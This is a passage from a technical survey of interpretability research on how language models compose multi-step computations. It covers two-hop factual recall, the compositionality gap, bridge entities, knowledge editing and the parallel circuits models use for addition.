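3. In the example of the function, each colour on the right attends to its symbol on the left. Pink belongs to D, which stands third in "A S D", so pink acquires the information that the first colour of the answer comes from the third place.
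4. As the decoder begins its answer, one of its heads attends to the first colour on the right of that example, pink, and reads off "third".
5. An output head looks for the colour whose position in the question is "third", finds red and copies it. The decoder then returns to step 4 for the next colour.

The order of operations is part of the explanation here because step 2 depends on a label from step 1. The heads for the two steps sit in successive encoder layers. The model processes the question and the function separately until the output head, where a query carrying "third" matches a key carrying "third". Working this out requires knowing both which heads belong to the circuit and that they pass on positions.

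Tang and colleagues tested that claim by swapping the position information of A and B at the start of the chain while keeping the output head's query fixed. The head's attention moved from red to blue, as the account predicts. The swap did not change the whole answer, because other heads do similar work and would have needed the same intervention. It is also unknown whether large models contain anything this orderly.

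The parts of a network that connect two skills may not belong to either skill's circuit. Sheng and Fu trained transformers with about 416 million parameters to choose the next step in short formal proofs. Some problems needed one rule, such as proving "p and q" from p and q. Others needed two, such as proving "(p and q) or r" from p and q alone. To prove this, the model has to choose the left side of the "or" and build the "and" inside it.

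The circuits for two-rule proofs contained what Sheng and Fu call bridge components, which appeared in none of the corresponding one-rule circuits. After supervised training, the models went through reinforcement learning on two-rule proofs. They improved most in the training conditions where bridge components made up the largest share of the circuit. This is a correlation, and an extraction method can miss components that a one-rule circuit uses. Ablation gives stronger evidence. When Sheng and Fu removed the bridge components from a model whose training had forced most of its weights to zero, accuracy fell on two-rule proofs but largely held up on one-rule proofs. The combined task therefore needed components that a union of the one-rule circuits would have left out.

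## Two-step questions: using one recalled fact to find another

The question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" never mentions Texas, but a model that works out the answer has to find Texas before it can find Austin. Researchers call the unstated middle item the bridge entity and each step a hop. Unlike in the syllable recogniser, the second step needs the result of the first. If the model answers straight away, both steps have to happen within a single forward pass.

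A correct answer does not prove that the model took both steps. Dallas and Austin may have appeared together so often in the training text that the model links them without first recalling Texas.

### Dallas, Texas and Austin in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". They drew an attribution graph and grouped its features by meaning. The two-step path runs as follows:

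1. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas.
2. Features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capital cities in general.
3. The Texas features and the "say a capital" features together activate "say Austin" features, which raise the logit of "Austin".

One line of processing therefore identifies which state the question concerns, and another identifies what kind of answer is needed. Both lead to "say Austin". The graph also contains a direct link from the Dallas features to "say Austin". The model uses both this direct route and the route through Texas on the same prompt.

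The researchers then suppressed each group of features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas and "say Austin" features but hardly changed "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but had little effect on the Texas features. When the researchers suppressed "say a capital", the model continued the sentence with something other than a capital. Either line can therefore fail without the other, as expected from the graph.

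In a harder test, Lindsey and colleagues changed the bridge entity without changing the question. They first traced the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find a group of California features. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If it had memorised the step from Dallas to Austin, replacing Texas would have made no difference, so the second step evidently works on whatever state it receives.

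The swap does not show how much the shortcut contributes on an ordinary run. The researchers chose how strongly to activate the new features, and a strong enough signal could override a shortcut that normally contributes substantially to the answer. The swaps that needed a stronger signal were those where the replacement was not a US state, which suggests to Lindsey and colleagues that such places fit less naturally into the mechanism for this question.

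### The same steps in single neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for these steps in a different model, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They traced the model's own MLP neurons instead of features.

The researchers wrote 50 questions like the one about Dallas. For the Dallas question, an automatic search found 257 neurons that each noticeably influenced the most likely next tokens. The researchers read the machine-written descriptions of these neurons and picked 23 neurons whose descriptions were especially meaningful. These fell into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin".

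Some of the labels fit loosely. One of the two Dallas neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas, and one of the three "say Austin" neurons relates to words ending in "un". The researchers also knew from the work on Claude which groups to expect, so finding the same six by hand is weak evidence that the two models work alike. The steering results are stronger evidence. Arora and colleagues multiplied each group's activity by a chosen factor, and for every group except "state" this changed the model's top answer in a way that matched the label. Suppressing the Texas neurons, for example, again produced the capitals of other states.

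They also tested one "say a capital" neuron, in layer 23, on all 50 questions. By scaling only this neuron's activity, they could change the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. The wrong answer "Texas" is informative because a model that completed only the first step would be expected to give it.

### How often the combination fails

A model that knows both facts can still get the combined question wrong. Press and colleagues named this failure the compositionality gap in 2022, after testing OpenAI's GPT-3 models on two-step questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, repeated the test on newer models and a wider range of tasks. They write each task as $g(f(x))$, where $f$ is the first step and $g$ the second. For the Dallas question, $x$ is Dallas, $f(x)$ is Texas and $g(f(x))$ is Austin.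 Their 18 tasks include these:

| Task | $x$ | $f(x)$ | $g(f(x))$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth year of a song's artist | Heartbreak Hotel | Elvis Presley | 1935 |
| Spanish for a word's opposite | bogus | authentic | auténtico |
| Capital of a park's country | Mount Rainier National Park | United States | Washington, D.C. |
| Add 10, then double | 699 | 709 | 1418 |

The gap counts only the cases in which the model gets each step right on its own:

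$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{both steps right, combination wrong}}{\text{both steps right}}.$$

Suppose a model answers 200 questions about songs, and for 120 of them it knows both the artist and the artist's birth year. If it answers 78 of those 120 combined questions correctly, it fails on 42, so the gap is 42/120, or 35%. The other 80 questions do not count, even if the model guesses some correctly.

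Khandelwal and Pavlick gave each model ten worked examples and then a question, and accepted only exact matches. The version of Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters had a gap of between 20% and 100%, depending on the task. They compared a larger set of models on four of the tasks, with 100 examples of each:

| Comparison | Gap for the first model | Gap for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
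| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Size helps less and less as models grow, and the gap did not shrink at all between the Llama 3 models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. The reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering. A model that writes "Elvis Presley" there can read the name back on a later pass and look up the birth year as a one-step question, instead of fitting both steps into one pass. This may explain the improvement, but Khandelwal and Pavlick point out that nobody outside OpenAI can say why o4-mini does so much better than GPT-4o. All these models date from 2024 and 2025, and we can't tell from these figures how large the gap is in current ones.

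### Composing the steps or answering directly

A model that gets the combination right may or may not have computed the intermediate value. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for that value with the logit lens, which converts the residual stream from the middle of the network into vocabulary scores, as the model normally does only after the last layer. If "authentic" ranks near the top halfway through the network in the task that starts with "bogus", the model has probably found the opposite before translating it.

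Their detailed analysis used Llama 3 with 3 billion parameters, and only questions where the model got each step and the combination right. They found two patterns. In compositional processing, $x$ is readable first, then $f(x)$, then $g(f(x))$. The model did this on nearly every example when asked to translate a word's opposite into Spanish. In direct processing, the answer appears without any detectable trace of $f(x)$. For example, the model gave the birth year of a film's director with no sign of the director. Tasks of the same form can differ. When the model had to add a number and then double the result, even the choice of number affected whether the intermediate sum was visible. In 82% of individual examples, there was either a strong trace of the intermediate value or almost none.

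Direct processing was not much less accurate. Across tasks, the strength of the trace accounted for only 22% of the variation in accuracy ($r^2 = 0.22$).

A better clue to which pattern the model uses came from the vectors at the two ends of the network. Each token has an input vector, or embedding, with which the residual stream starts, and an output vector, or unembedding, which the model uses to compute the token's logit. Khandelwal and Pavlick asked whether a single fixed shift $t$ would carry every input of a task to its answer:

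$$u_{g(f(x))} \approx e_x + t,$$

where $e_x$ is the average embedding of the input's tokens and $u$ the unembedding of the answer's first token. They estimated the shift from 100 examples and checked it on the rest. The better the shift worked for a task, the weaker the trace of the intermediate value, with $r^2 = 0.65$. The average over all the models they tested was similar, at 0.66. The model may therefore skip the intermediate step where its vectors already place questions and answers in a regular relation. This is a correlation over the dozen tasks that had enough correct answers, so training could also have produced both the geometry and the direct route without one causing the other.

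Both patterns can occur on the same prompt. By this measure, Claude's processing of the Dallas question would count as compositional because Claude represents Texas internally, even though the shortcut also operates.

### Reading a value and testing whether the model uses it

The logit lens can show that Texas is readable at some layer, but not that any later layer uses it. The Texas features might become active whenever Dallas is mentioned, as a by-product, while the model computes the answer another way. Failing to find Texas with the lens doesn't prove it is absent either, because the model may represent it in a form the lens cannot decode.

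Only an intervention, such as the swap from Texas to California, can show that the model uses the intermediate value. Khandelwal and Pavlick also ran an intervention, and its results supported what they had read with the logit lens. When the model got the combination wrong, the intermediate value was much harder to read, but they found little evidence that its absence caused the mistakes.

This distinction matters for the competing explanations of why chains fail, because much of the evidence is about the layer where a value first becomes readable.

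### Whether the bridge entity arrives too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, proposed that the model often finds the bridge entity, but too late. They built 82,020 questions from the database Wikidata, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, they removed any question that a model could answer from just "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is". They then compared questions that a model answered correctly with questions that it failed despite knowing both facts, the cases that make up the compositionality gap.

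The researchers used a method called Patchscopes to read the bridge entity. They recorded the residual stream at the word "Imagine" and inserted it into a second prompt, at a placeholder following a list of names with short descriptions. The model then described whatever the inserted vector represented. If it wrote about John Lennon, the researchers concluded that the vector at "Imagine" already encoded him. They used the same method to read the final answer from the last word of the question.

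They did this in six models. The table gives the average layer at which each item first became readable:

| Model | Layers in model | Bridge entity, question answered correctly | Bridge entity, question answered wrongly | Final answer, question answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32 | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B | 40 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
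| Llama 3 70B | 80 | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 |

In every model, the bridge entity appeared before the answer. Biran and colleagues infer three stages: early layers identify John Lennon at the word "Imagine", middle layers move that information to the end of the question, and later layers find his spouse. The second step can fail because the fact that Lennon married Ono may be available only in layers that have already run.

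The layer measurements are better evidence that the two steps happen in order than that failures come from a late first step. The bridge entity appeared 0.2 to 3 layers later in failed questions than in successful ones in four of the six models, and slightly earlier in the other two. It was readable in only 41% to 78% of cases.

Biran and colleagues tested the idea more directly with back-patching. They took the residual stream from a later layer, inserted it at the same word in an earlier layer and let the model continue, which in effect gave it extra layers to finish the task. For up to 66% of the questions that a model had answered wrongly, at least one such patch produced the right answer. The model already had the knowledge it needed in those cases, since the patch added none. The 66% is an upper bound, though, because a question counted as repaired if any combination of source and target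 layers worked. Without knowing the answer in advance, one would need another way to choose the right combination.

### Answers that become readable before the bridge

If a model works through a chain one hop at a time, each entity should become readable before the one that depends on it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, checked this on MQuAKE, a set of questions with up to four hops. They used Patchscopes on two models, GPT-J with 6 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion, and looked at questions for which the model had the final answer and every separate fact right. They compared the first bridge entity, read at the question's subject, with the final answer, read at the last token:

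| Model | Hops | First bridge entity readable from layer | Final answer readable from layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 2 | 4.35 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J | 3 | 3.60 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J | 4 | 5.37 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 4.61 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 4.08 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4 | 5.61 | 4.24 |

For two-hop questions, the bridge entity becomes readable before the answer, as Biran and colleagues had found. For four-hop questions in Llama, the answer becomes readable before even the first bridge entity. For three-hop questions in Llama, it comes after the first bridge entity but well before the second, which on average becomes readable at the subject only at layer 7.41. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. The evidence from these averages comes mostly from Llama. GPT-J shows hardly any inversion, though it answered only 42 four-hop questions correctly. Liu and colleagues also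 report that inversion becomes more common in individual questions as the number of hops grows.

Liu and colleagues propose a process of recall and extraction instead of a strict chain. Early MLP layers recall many facts that might be relevant, some more strongly than others. At the subject, this recall deepens from layer to layer. At later words, the wording so far also prompts the model to recall likely answers directly, without first recalling the bridge entities. Attention in deeper layers then extracts the answer from what the model has recalled. On this view, a sequence of hops is only the most probable route, and a shortcut occurs when the early recall of likely answers determines the final answer. Liu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models still answered some multi-hop questions after researchers had removed their knowledge of the first hop.

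An answer that is readable this early could be there by chance and have no effect on the output. To test for an effect, the researchers used activation patching. They copied single internal values from a run with noise added to the subject into a normal run and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, replacing values in early layers at the last few words lowered the probability more than replacing values at the subject, and the drop grew with the number of hops. In Llama, replacing values at the last words lowered it much less than replacing values at the subject.

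The inversion is clearest in Llama, where the early guess appears to matter less. GPT-J shows little inversion but seems to rely on early activity at the end of the question. This difference does not refute recall and extraction, which allows the importance of the guess to vary with the strength of the model. But it does make the early appearance of the answer in Llama poor evidence that the model skips the chain. The dispute also leaves Biran and colleagues' account of two-hop questions mostly intact, since Liu and colleagues found no inversion on those questions.

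The researchers attribute the failures to two problems. Early layers recall the later facts in the chain only weakly when the question is long, and deeper attention layers sometimes do not raise the right answer above the bridge entities. Both observations come from reading the model's internal values on failed questions, so they describe how failures differ from successes but do not prove the cause.

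### A fact that only the lower layers can use

In a commercial model, nobody knows exactly which facts appeared together in training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, avoided this problem by training a small eight-layer transformer from scratch on invented facts. These facts linked 2,000 made-up entities to one another through 20 relations, which gave 40,000 single facts. The model was trained on all of them, and also on 273,600 two-hop chains, each joining two facts. The researchers built the chains from only 95% of the facts, so the remaining 5% appeared only as single facts.

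The model learned to answer new chains if the second fact had appeared in other chains during training. Later in training, it could do this even when the first fact had never appeared in a chain. When the second fact had only appeared alone, the model failed no matter how long it was trained.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the upper layers learn. In a two-step question, the model has identified the bridge entity by layer 5, and the layers above have to combine it with the second relation. But when the model learns a single fact, the lower layers find the answer from the words, and the upper layers only convert it into an output. If "Austin is the capital of Texas" were such a fact, the lower layers could get from the word "Texas" to Austin. In a two-step question, the upper layers would receive Texas as an internal result, and they would never have learned to get from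 that to Austin.

Two experiments support this. In the first, the researchers replaced the bridge entity's vector at layer 5 with a vector for the same entity taken from a different fact. Early in training, this usually made the answer wrong. It stopped doing so around the time the model began to succeed on new chains, so the model had come to represent the entity the same way whichever fact it came from. In the second, they tried to predict the final layer's activity from layer 5 with a single matrix. This worked almost perfectly for single facts and noticeably less well for chains, as expected if the upper layers only convert an existing answer for single facts but have to compute the answer for chains.

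The explanation also suggested a repair. Zhang and colleagues gave the top four layers the same weights as the bottom four, so that the network passes its intermediate result through the same machinery twice. The layers that know the second fact then get a chance to apply it to the bridge entity. The looped model's accuracy on new chains was:

| First fact | Second fact | Looped model |
|---|---|---|
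| Seen in chains | Seen in chains | 100% |
| Seen only alone | Seen in chains | 97% |
| Seen in chains | Seen only alone | 97% |
| Seen only alone | Seen only alone | 84% |

The gain was smaller on sentences about real entities, where two architectures reached 74% and 79% when only the second fact was new to chains, and 62% and 66% when both were. Looping also made the bridge entity's vector more similar to the vector for the same entity as an input word. In the ordinary model, the cosine similarity between the bridge entity's vector at layer 5 and the input word's vector was about 0, where 1 means the same direction. In the looped model, the similarity was 0.81.

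This is the most complete of the explanations, because the researchers controlled the training data and changed the architecture to test their account. It also explains back-patching, which returns the bridge entity by hand to layers that may store the next fact. It is uncertain how far the account applies to large models. Well-known facts appear in many forms and many arguments in their training text, so few of these facts would have appeared only in isolation. If the account holds for large models, the gap should be widest for obscure facts that rarely appear in the text as a second step.

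### Heads that carry the bridge entity

A chain could also break between the two steps, if the bridge entity does not reach the place where the second step uses it. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible for this transfer in Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. They built their questions as Biran and colleagues did, in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, and kept only those for which the model could recall both facts and could not use a shortcut. Llama still got 6,521 of the 10,059 English questions wrong, a compositionality gap of 65%. Excluding shortcuts makes this test harder than the one Khandelwal and Pavlick used.

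The search had three parts. The researchers first estimated how much each head contributed when the model had to find the bridge entity (FH), when it had to answer the full question (TH), and when the prompt supplied the bridge entity and asked only for the second step (SH). They combined the three estimates, put on a common scale by $z$, into one score:

$$\mathrm{BRS} = z(I_{\mathrm{FH}}) + z(I_{\mathrm{TH}}) - z(I_{\mathrm{SH}}).$$

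A head scores highly if it matters more when the model must work out the bridge entity than when the prompt provides it. The researchers then kept only the heads whose ablation made the right answer less likely. For heads that scored highly in only one language, they also used Patchscopes to check that the bridge entity was readable in the same layer.

Of the 5,120 heads in each model, 70 in Llama and 42 in Qwen were used for all the languages. Each model also had sets of various sizes for individual languages, with little overlap between them. Ablating the shared heads raised the negative log-likelihood of the right answer by 0.84 to 2.07, depending on the model and language, so the answer's probability typically fell by a factor of 2.3 to 8. The effect was 39 to 89 times that of ablating random heads from the same layers.

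Kim and colleagues then amplified the shared heads on questions that the model had answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language. Doubling the heads' output corrected between 37% and 52% of these mistakes in Llama and between 12% and 35% in Qwen. Amplifying random heads corrected about 10% in Llama and 5% in Qwen. In the corrected cases, the model already had the facts, and strengthening what some heads wrote to the residual stream was enough to recover the answer.

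It is less certain that these heads carry the bridge entity. The Patchscopes check reads a whole layer rather than a single head, and the researchers did not apply it to the shared heads. The score was meant to distinguish heads that transfer the bridge entity from heads that are generally useful, but its middle term alone ranks the heads almost the same way (a correlation of 0.96), so the search mostly found heads that matter for two-step questions in some way. The shared heads' output was also about as large when the model failed as when it succeeded (within about 1%). Amplification may therefore compensate for some other fault, such as information sent in the wrong direction. Kim and colleagues leave the cause open.

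### Changing one fact and its consequences

Knowledge editing changes a fact in a trained model without retraining the whole model. If an edit gives a country a new prime minister, the model should also change its answer about which party the prime minister leads, but often it does not. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, measured this on 3,000 invented edits from MQuAKE. One widely used method, ROME, alters an MLP layer where the model seems to store the fact. After ROME had edited GPT-2 XL, the model gave the new fact 61.5% of the time when asked directly, but correctly answered only 12.5% of the questions that build on it.

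Zhao and colleagues suspected that ROME updates the stored fact but not the parts of the network that use it in a chain. Their own method, MCircKE, first estimates which connections matter for a chained question and keeps the few thousand most important. It then trains small additional matrices, of the kind used in LoRA, only in the modules that those connections join. They compared it with ROME and with CaKE, which trains the model on extra chained questions about the new fact:

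| Method | GPT-2 XL, new fact | GPT-2 XL, chains | GPT-J, new fact | GPT-J, chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 61.5% | 12.5% | 52.5% | 23.2% |
| CaKE | 76.7% | 40.5% | 85.3% | 56.3% |
| MCircKE | 73.9% | 49.0% | 85.2% | 59.3% |

A further test on 1,000 edits to GPT-2 Large varied which parts of the network the training could change:

| Parts changed | New fact | Chains |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 61.4% | 39.3% |
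| All MLPs, nothing else | 58.9% | 26.0% |
| Random connections, as many as in the circuit | 26.4% | 15.1% |
| The circuit for the chain | 73.2% | 67.7% |

Changing only the MLPs worked nearly as well as changing everything for recalling the new fact, but much worse for using it. This fits the idea that storing a fact and passing it on depend partly on different components. Limiting the number of connections also hurt use more than recall. With only 100 to 300 connections, GPT-2 Large still recalled about 62% of the new facts, but its accuracy on four-hop questions fell to about 25%.

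Zhao and colleagues also sorted attention heads by whether they had more effect on the bridge entity or on the final answer, and found that the heads with more effect on the bridge entity tend to be in earlier layers. This agrees with the order that Biran and colleagues described. But Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on the bridge entity with a separate question that asked for it directly, so their result doesn't show that the earlier heads supply the bridge entity when the model answers the full question.

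The editing results have a similar limit. MCircKE looks for its circuit with chained prompts built from the original facts. These prompts give it information about the chain that ROME lacks, which may explain some of its advantage. Even with this information, GPT-J got about four in ten of the chained questions wrong.

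## Addition: parallel paths that meet in one answer

In a two-step question, the second step needs the result of the first, but Claude 3.5 Haiku does addition along parallel paths. To add 36 and 59, it works out the rough size of the sum and its last digit in parallel, then combines the two to get 95. When asked how it did this, it describes the sequential method that children learn in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, write down the 5, carry the 1 and then add the tens.

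### The two paths for 36 + 59

Lindsey and colleagues traced the model's answer to the prompt "calc: 36+59=". To see what each feature in the graph responds to, they measured its activity at the equals sign for all 10,000 prompts of this form with numbers from 0 to 99. They plotted each feature's activity on a grid, with one number along each axis. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band, and a feature that depends on last digits as a regular pattern of dots.

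One path estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding a number near 57 activate features for adding something near 36 to something near 60, and these activate features for a sum near 92. The other path finds the sum's last digit. Features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a lookup feature for that pair of endings, which activates features for a sum ending in 5. The lookup feature works like one entry in a memorised addition table for single digits.

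The model needs such entries because of how neurons and features work. Each one adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. Suppose a feature receives $u(a)$ from the first number and $v(b)$ from the second, and is active when $u(a)+v(b)$ is above a threshold $c$. Whatever the values of $u$ and $v$,

$$[u(1)+v(4)] + [u(2)+v(3)] = [u(1)+v(3)] + [u(2)+v(4)].$$

If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is above $2c$. At least one bracket on the right must be above $c$, so the feature is also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. So no single feature can detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers. The model can instead use separate lookup features for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 that both activate a later feature for the sum.

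Suppressing features in the original model confirmed that the paths are largely separate. Suppressing the last-digit features of either number weakened the lookup feature and the features for a sum ending in 5, but left the size path mostly intact. Suppressing the rough-size features of either number weakened the size path but not the last-digit path.

### When a rough size and a last digit are enough

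Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the size path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 95. A range from 84 to 98 would also allow 85, and a range from 90 to 94 would contain no number ending in 5. The school method needs a carry to get from 8 tens to 9, but here the estimate of the whole sum already includes the carry.

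The network does not literally check a range. Both paths raise or lower the logits of possible answers, which one can sketch as

$$\mathrm{logit}(n) = r(n) + d(n \bmod 10),$$

where $r$ depends on how close $n$ is to the estimated size and $d$ depends only on its last digit. In the invented example below, $r$ is 5 for the estimate itself and falls by 0.5 for each unit of distance. Numbers ending in 5 get an extra 4.

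| Possible answer | Size score, estimate 92 | Last-digit score | Total, estimate 92 | Total, estimate 89 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 1.5 | 4 | 5.5 | 7 |
| 89 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 92 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 95 | 3.5 | 4 | 7.5 | 6 |
| 105 | −1.5 | 4 | 2.5 | 1 |

With an estimate of 92, the answer is 95. With an estimate of 89, which is too low by 6, the answer is 85. In this sketch, the estimate has to be within 5 of the true sum, and a larger miss gives an answer wrong by ten. The last-digit signal must also be strong enough. If it added only 1, 95 would score 4.5, which is lower than the score for 92.

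The actual model is less tidy. When the researchers suppressed the feature for a number ending in 6, it answered 98, as if it had looked up 9 + 9 instead of 6 + 9. If it had combined that final 8 with only an estimate near 92, one would expect 88, which is closer to 92 than 98 is. Other information must have favoured the nineties, and the model's graph does contain a third path, of medium precision. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 9 gave 91, which a similar substitution does not explain, because 6 + 6 would end in 2.

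### The same lookup feature in tables and citations

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in ordinary text that contains no plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues found these cases among the texts that activate it:

- In a table of business costs, the figure rises from $26,880 to $35,820 in the next row. The feature is presumably active because 26 thousand plus about 9 thousand makes about 35 thousand.
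- In a list of astronomical observations, a period starts at minute 6. Earlier periods lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicts an end at minute 45.
- In an academic citation, the journal *Polymer* appears with volume number 36, and the model has to predict the year. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so volume 36 belongs to 1959 + 36, or 1995.

The graph for the citation contains five of the features from the plain sums. These five features combine with one group of features for journals founded around 1960 and another for journals founded in years ending in 0, so the rough date and the last digit come from different features here too.

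To test whether the lookup feature matters in the citation, the researchers replaced it with the one for 9 + 9. The predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. Suppressing the feature also changed the prediction, mostly through its effect on the later sum features. These results show that the model uses its addition features to predict the publication year. For the other two texts, the only evidence is that the feature is active where adding 6 and 9 would help.

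None of this explains how the model recognises that it should add. In the citation, it has to identify the journal, recall roughly when it began and treat the volume number as a count of years. In the astronomical list, it has to work out the usual length of a period from earlier rows. Lindsey and colleagues leave this question for future work. Their graphs don't explain why the attention heads attend where they do, so they would leave out any part of the decision made through attention.

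### When 9 is only a step on the way

In the table, the list and the citation, the model has to write the sum straight away, but in a longer calculation it has to use the sum in a further step without writing it. Lindsey and colleagues traced the prompt "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", a line of code that the model completes with 27. By default, the features for 4 + 5 make the model more likely to output 9. The graph also contains features for the type of expression, which signal that a further step follows. When these are active, the features for 4 + 5 also activate circuits that use 9 in the multiplication.

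A later layer cannot determine from the number 9 alone whether to output it or multiply it by 3, so something else in the network has to mark it as an intermediate result. The same is true of two-step questions, where a model that identifies Texas as a step toward the answer "Austin" must not output "Texas".

The graph for 27 is one example, but *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (Yugeswardeenoo, Nukala and colleagues, 2025) looks for intermediate results in thousands of expressions. A Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion parameters correctly solved 4,401 of 8,547 problems with three one-digit numbers and two operations, such as 2 + 3 * 3. In 2,799 of those (64%), the logit lens showed the intermediate result as the top-ranked token at some layer between 16 and 27. For 2 + 3 * 3, that means the model would have output 9 if it had stopped at that layer,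 and the remaining layers replaced 9 with 11. In every case, the intermediate result reached the top only after an MLP had added its output.

As with the two-step questions, these readings do not show that the model uses the intermediate result, and the result may also have been present in the other 36% of cases.

Yugeswardeenoo and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could tell with 100% accuracy, from the vector at an operator sign, whether the model should carry out that operation first or second. They then swapped some of the numbers between the vectors at the plus and times signs. In several examples, the model switched to the answer produced by doing the operations in the wrong order. They had chosen which numbers to swap by how much each swap raised the wrong answer's score, so a few successes are weak evidence about how the model normally uses this information. The results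 do suggest that the order of operations is partly encoded at the operator signs.

### Heuristics, clock faces or separate digits

Researchers disagree about whether language models have a real method of addition. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) describes arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics". On this view, many neurons each respond to a simple pattern in the inputs or the result, such as a result between 200 and 290 or one that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. No neuron computes the sum, but enough of them together favour the right answer. Claude's individual features fit this description, and the two-path account adds that they are connected in a definite order, from the inputs through lookup features to features of the sum.

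Another account, which Subhash explains in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, is that models represent numbers on a helix (a straight line combined with several circles) and add them much as one adds angles on a clock face. On a dial with ten positions, 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. They add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180 degrees, the position of 5. The dial gives the last digit but not the size of the sum, which has to come from the line or from a dial with more positions. Like the two-path account, this one therefore separates the size of the sum from its last digit. The two accounts differ mainly in how they describe the computation.

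Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) propose in *Modular Arithmetic* that the units, tens and hundreds digits of the answer each have their own circuit. They studied three models that have a single token for each three-digit number, so the models had to produce all three digits in one pass. For each digit position, they selected the MLP neurons whose activity best distinguished different sums at that position, such as 7 + 1 and 4 + 3.

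They then copied the activity of one circuit from one problem into another. Given 347 + 231, the model should answer 578, and given 261 + 512, it should answer 773. With the units circuit from the second problem inserted into the first, the expected answer is 573. The table shows how often the models' answers to addition problems changed in exactly this way:

| Model | Only the units changed | Only the tens changed | Only the hundreds changed |
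|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

The results for the tens are the most informative, because a rough estimate of size has no obvious way to change the tens and leave the hundreds alone. A hundreds circuit could be such an estimate, and a units circuit would look much like Claude's last-digit path. The swaps worked least often for the tens in both Llama models, though not in OLMo. Baeumel and colleagues tried several cut-offs for choosing neurons and reported the most effective one for each circuit, so these are best-case figures. The circuits are also large. In Llama 3 8B, about 60% of the MLP neurons in an average layer belonged to one of them.

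None of these problems required carrying. In a test on Llama 3 8B that did, the researchers inserted the units circuit from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, into 347 + 231. The model's preference moved mainly towards 572, which has the new last digit and the old tens digit, and much less towards 582, which includes the carry. They conclude that a separate mechanism probably handles carries, but they did not find it.

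This result is hard to explain with the simplest version of the two-path account. If the model combined an estimate near 578 with a last digit of 2, it should favour 582, the closest number ending in 2. Claude's answer of 98 instead of 88 shows the same tendency to keep the leading digits. Both models seem to represent the leading digits more precisely than a rough estimate would allow.

Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristic neurons may be fragments of digit circuits. In a small follow-up, they found a neuron for even results in the units circuit and one for results from 900 to 999 in the hundreds circuit. If this holds more widely, a list of heuristics and a set of digit circuits could describe the same neurons at different levels of detail. Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, also found that the individual digits of the sum become readable in Llama 3 8B before the answer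 ranks first, though this evidence comes from reading the model's activity without changing it. There is good evidence that models treat the last digit separately from the rest of the sum, but it is still unclear how they determine the other digits when there is a carry.

### How separate arithmetic is from language

A journal citation requires both addition and knowledge of texts. In *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) tested whether the two abilities share circuits. They used ten tasks and five models: three sizes of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. For each task, they estimated how much every connection in the network mattered and kept the top 2.5%.

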